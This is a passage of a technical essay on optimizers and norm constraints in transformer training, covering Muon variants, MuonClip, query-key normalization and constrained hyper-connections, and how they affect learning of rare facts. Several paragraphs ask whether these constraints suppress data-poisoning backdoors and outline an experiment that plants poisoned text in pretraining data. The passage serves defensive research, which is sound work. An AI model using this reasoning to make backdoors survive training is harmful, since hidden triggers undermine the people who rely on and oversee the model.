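The weights don't need a fixed size. Under plain Muon without weight decay, the spectral norms of weight matrices drift upward during training. *Muown* (Lion, Hübler and colleagues, 2026) traces most of that drift to the growing lengths of the rows. Controlling those lengths improved perplexity (a measure of prediction error) in models with 124 million to 2.7 billion parameters. *MuonGS* (2026) instead relaxes the control, removing the part of each update that points directly along the weights and letting the overall norm grow slowly. In long training runs, this gave lower perplexity than a method that fixes the norm.

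### What the stability methods in large models bound

Developers of large models mostly use constraints to prevent training from failing, and they choose limits that leave plenty of room for useful computation.

**Query-key normalization** rescales every query and key to a standard size before attention compares them. With 64 entries per vector and the usual divisor $\sqrt{d}$, the scores lie between −8 and 8. The largest possible gap, 16, is just enough to give one token among a million about 90 percent of the weight, and a learned scale factor can widen the range. Hu, Zhang and colleagues tested this normalization in an image generator with 130 million parameters. It prevented the late divergence that occurred in some training runs without it, and the images were better than those from models that had orthogonal blocks instead.

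MuonClip, which Moonshot AI used to train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, shrinks an attention head's query and key weights when the head's largest attention score exceeds 100. It leaves the other weights unchanged. A limit of 100 is far above the gap of 16 needed for sharp retrieval, so it should do little to prevent retrieval or a backdoor. *Musec* (2026) reports that in a medium-sized NanoGPT model trained at a high learning rate, spectral norms reached 300 to 400 under plain Muon. MuonClip reduced them somewhat for the query and key matrices but not for the rest. Clipping the singular values in the optimizer instead kept the norms below 10 throughout the model.

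Spectral reparameterization, which Zhai and colleagues proposed in 2023, divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm and multiplies the result by a learned number, which becomes the new spectral norm. Training can raise that norm as far as doing so helps with the task, so the method makes the gain easier to control but doesn't cap it.

**Manifold-constrained hyper-connections**, the method of Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek, limit only the mixing between parallel residual streams. As *DeepSeek-V4* writes it, a layer computes

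$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\,F_l(A_l X_l),$$

where $F_l$ is the attention or feed-forward block, $A_l$ reads from the streams and $C_l$ writes the result back. The constraint limits only the spectral norm of $B_l$, so $F_l$ can amplify a trigger as before.

This is also the only one of the four methods for which the evidence here includes separate scores for reasoning, reading and factual knowledge. The models have 27 billion parameters, and the scores are percentages:

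| Test | Ordinary residual connections | Hyper-connections, unconstrained | Hyper-connections, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reasoning about a given paragraph) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |

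The constrained model beat the unconstrained one on every test except MATH, and its final loss was 0.021 lower than the ordinary model's. With four streams, training took 6.7 percent longer. A serious loss of reading ability or knowledge would probably have lowered the constrained model's scores on DROP and TriviaQA, though neither test isolates long-range retrieval or rare facts.

These gains come from letting the streams mix. In an earlier test of unconstrained hyper-connections, replacing the identity matrix with a learned one accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 reduction in loss. The gains aren't evidence for isometry, since an ordinary residual path copies the hidden state unchanged and is already exactly isometric. The constraint keeps the mixing from becoming unstable, but it also rules out some kinds of mixing, because a matrix without negative entries can't subtract one stream from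 another. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) aims to relax such restrictions.

### Why flatter updates help with rare facts

*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that evening out the singular values of every weight update, as Muon does, helps a model learn rare facts. This is partial evidence against the idea that rare behaviors depend on a few unusually large singular values. If they did, evening out the spectrum ought to weaken them.

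Their explanation treats a weight matrix as a memory that maps each question to its answer. If $s_i$ is the vector for a question, such as where the United Nations has its headquarters, and $o_i$ is the vector for its answer, the matrix can store all the facts as a sum:

$$W = \sum_i o_i s_i^\top .$$

When the vectors for different facts are orthogonal, each fact has its own singular direction. Early in training, the gradient is roughly a sum with one term per fact, each multiplied by the fact's frequency in the data. Suppose one fact appears in 1 percent of the examples and another in 0.01 percent. Their singular values in the gradient are then about 0.01 and 0.0001, and gradient descent learns the common fact 100 times as fast. Muon replaces both values with 1 and learns the two facts at the same speed.

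Wang and colleagues tested this with invented biographies of more than 200,000 people. They included a few people very often in the training data and most only rarely, then trained a model with 160 million parameters to answer questions about them. Whether trained with Muon, Adam or ordinary gradient descent with momentum, the model answered nearly perfectly about the people who appeared often. On the rare ones, it was much more accurate with Muon than with Adam, and least accurate with gradient descent.

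The benefit came mainly from the matrices thought to store facts, which are the attention value and output matrices and those in the feed-forward layers. Using Muon only for these preserved most of its advantage on rare people, while using it only for queries and keys helped little. On ordinary web text, in one version of the model, using Muon only for the fact-storing matrices achieved 94 percent of its full improvement in loss over Adam, while using it only for queries and keys achieved 9 percent.

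They also proved a version of the result for a one-layer memory with orthogonal facts, some more frequent than others. By the time Muon has learned one fact almost perfectly, it has learned all of them almost equally well. With a single step of gradient descent, the probability of the worst-learned answer approaches zero as the number of facts grows. Adam can produce either outcome, depending on how the vectors for the facts overlap.

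In this account, rare facts start out in the smallest singular values of the gradient, so evening out the spectrum strengthens them. A poisoned example is also a rare pairing of an input with an output, so the same mechanism should help a model learn a backdoor, although Wang and colleagues tested only facts. Backdoored image classifiers, however, had trigger channels with unusually large weights, so where a rare behavior ends up may depend on the architecture and on how normalization rescales its signal.

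The result concerns updates, and flat updates do not guarantee a flat weight matrix, because the weights accumulate thousands of them. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured the trained weights and found flatter spectra with Muon than with Adam across ten random starts. But a matrix with a flat spectrum can still have a large norm, such as the 300 to 400 seen under plain Muon, and forcing whole matrices to be orthogonal raised the loss even with Muon updates. Testing whether the spectrum of the weights itself matters for rare facts would require varying it while keeping the optimizer the same. The models of Hu, Zhang and colleagues do roughly this, so testing them on facts of known frequency would be a good start.

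### The tests still missing

Newhouse and colleagues report loss, accuracy and activation sizes for their language models, but no tests of retrieval, reasoning or rare knowledge. The most useful tests would compare models with equal loss, because a model that predicts text better usually does better on every other test too. If a constrained model had the same loss as an ordinary one but found fewer planted sentences in long texts, the constraint would probably have changed which abilities the model acquired. Their best constrained model and the speedrun baseline both have a loss of 3.280, so these two could be compared. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) also released model checkpoints in *Lipschitz Bounded Neural Networks*.

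None of the studies of constrained transformer training reports planting a backdoor. Fine-tuning the released models on poisoned text would take little compute as a first experiment, but a proper test would put the poison in the original training data, along with harmless facts that appear equally often, and compare how well the backdoor and the facts survive as the ceiling falls from 16 toward 1. A 145-million-parameter model is large enough for that experiment but too small for demanding reasoning tests. Those would require training under a whole-network bound at a scale closer to DeepSeek's 27 billion parameters.
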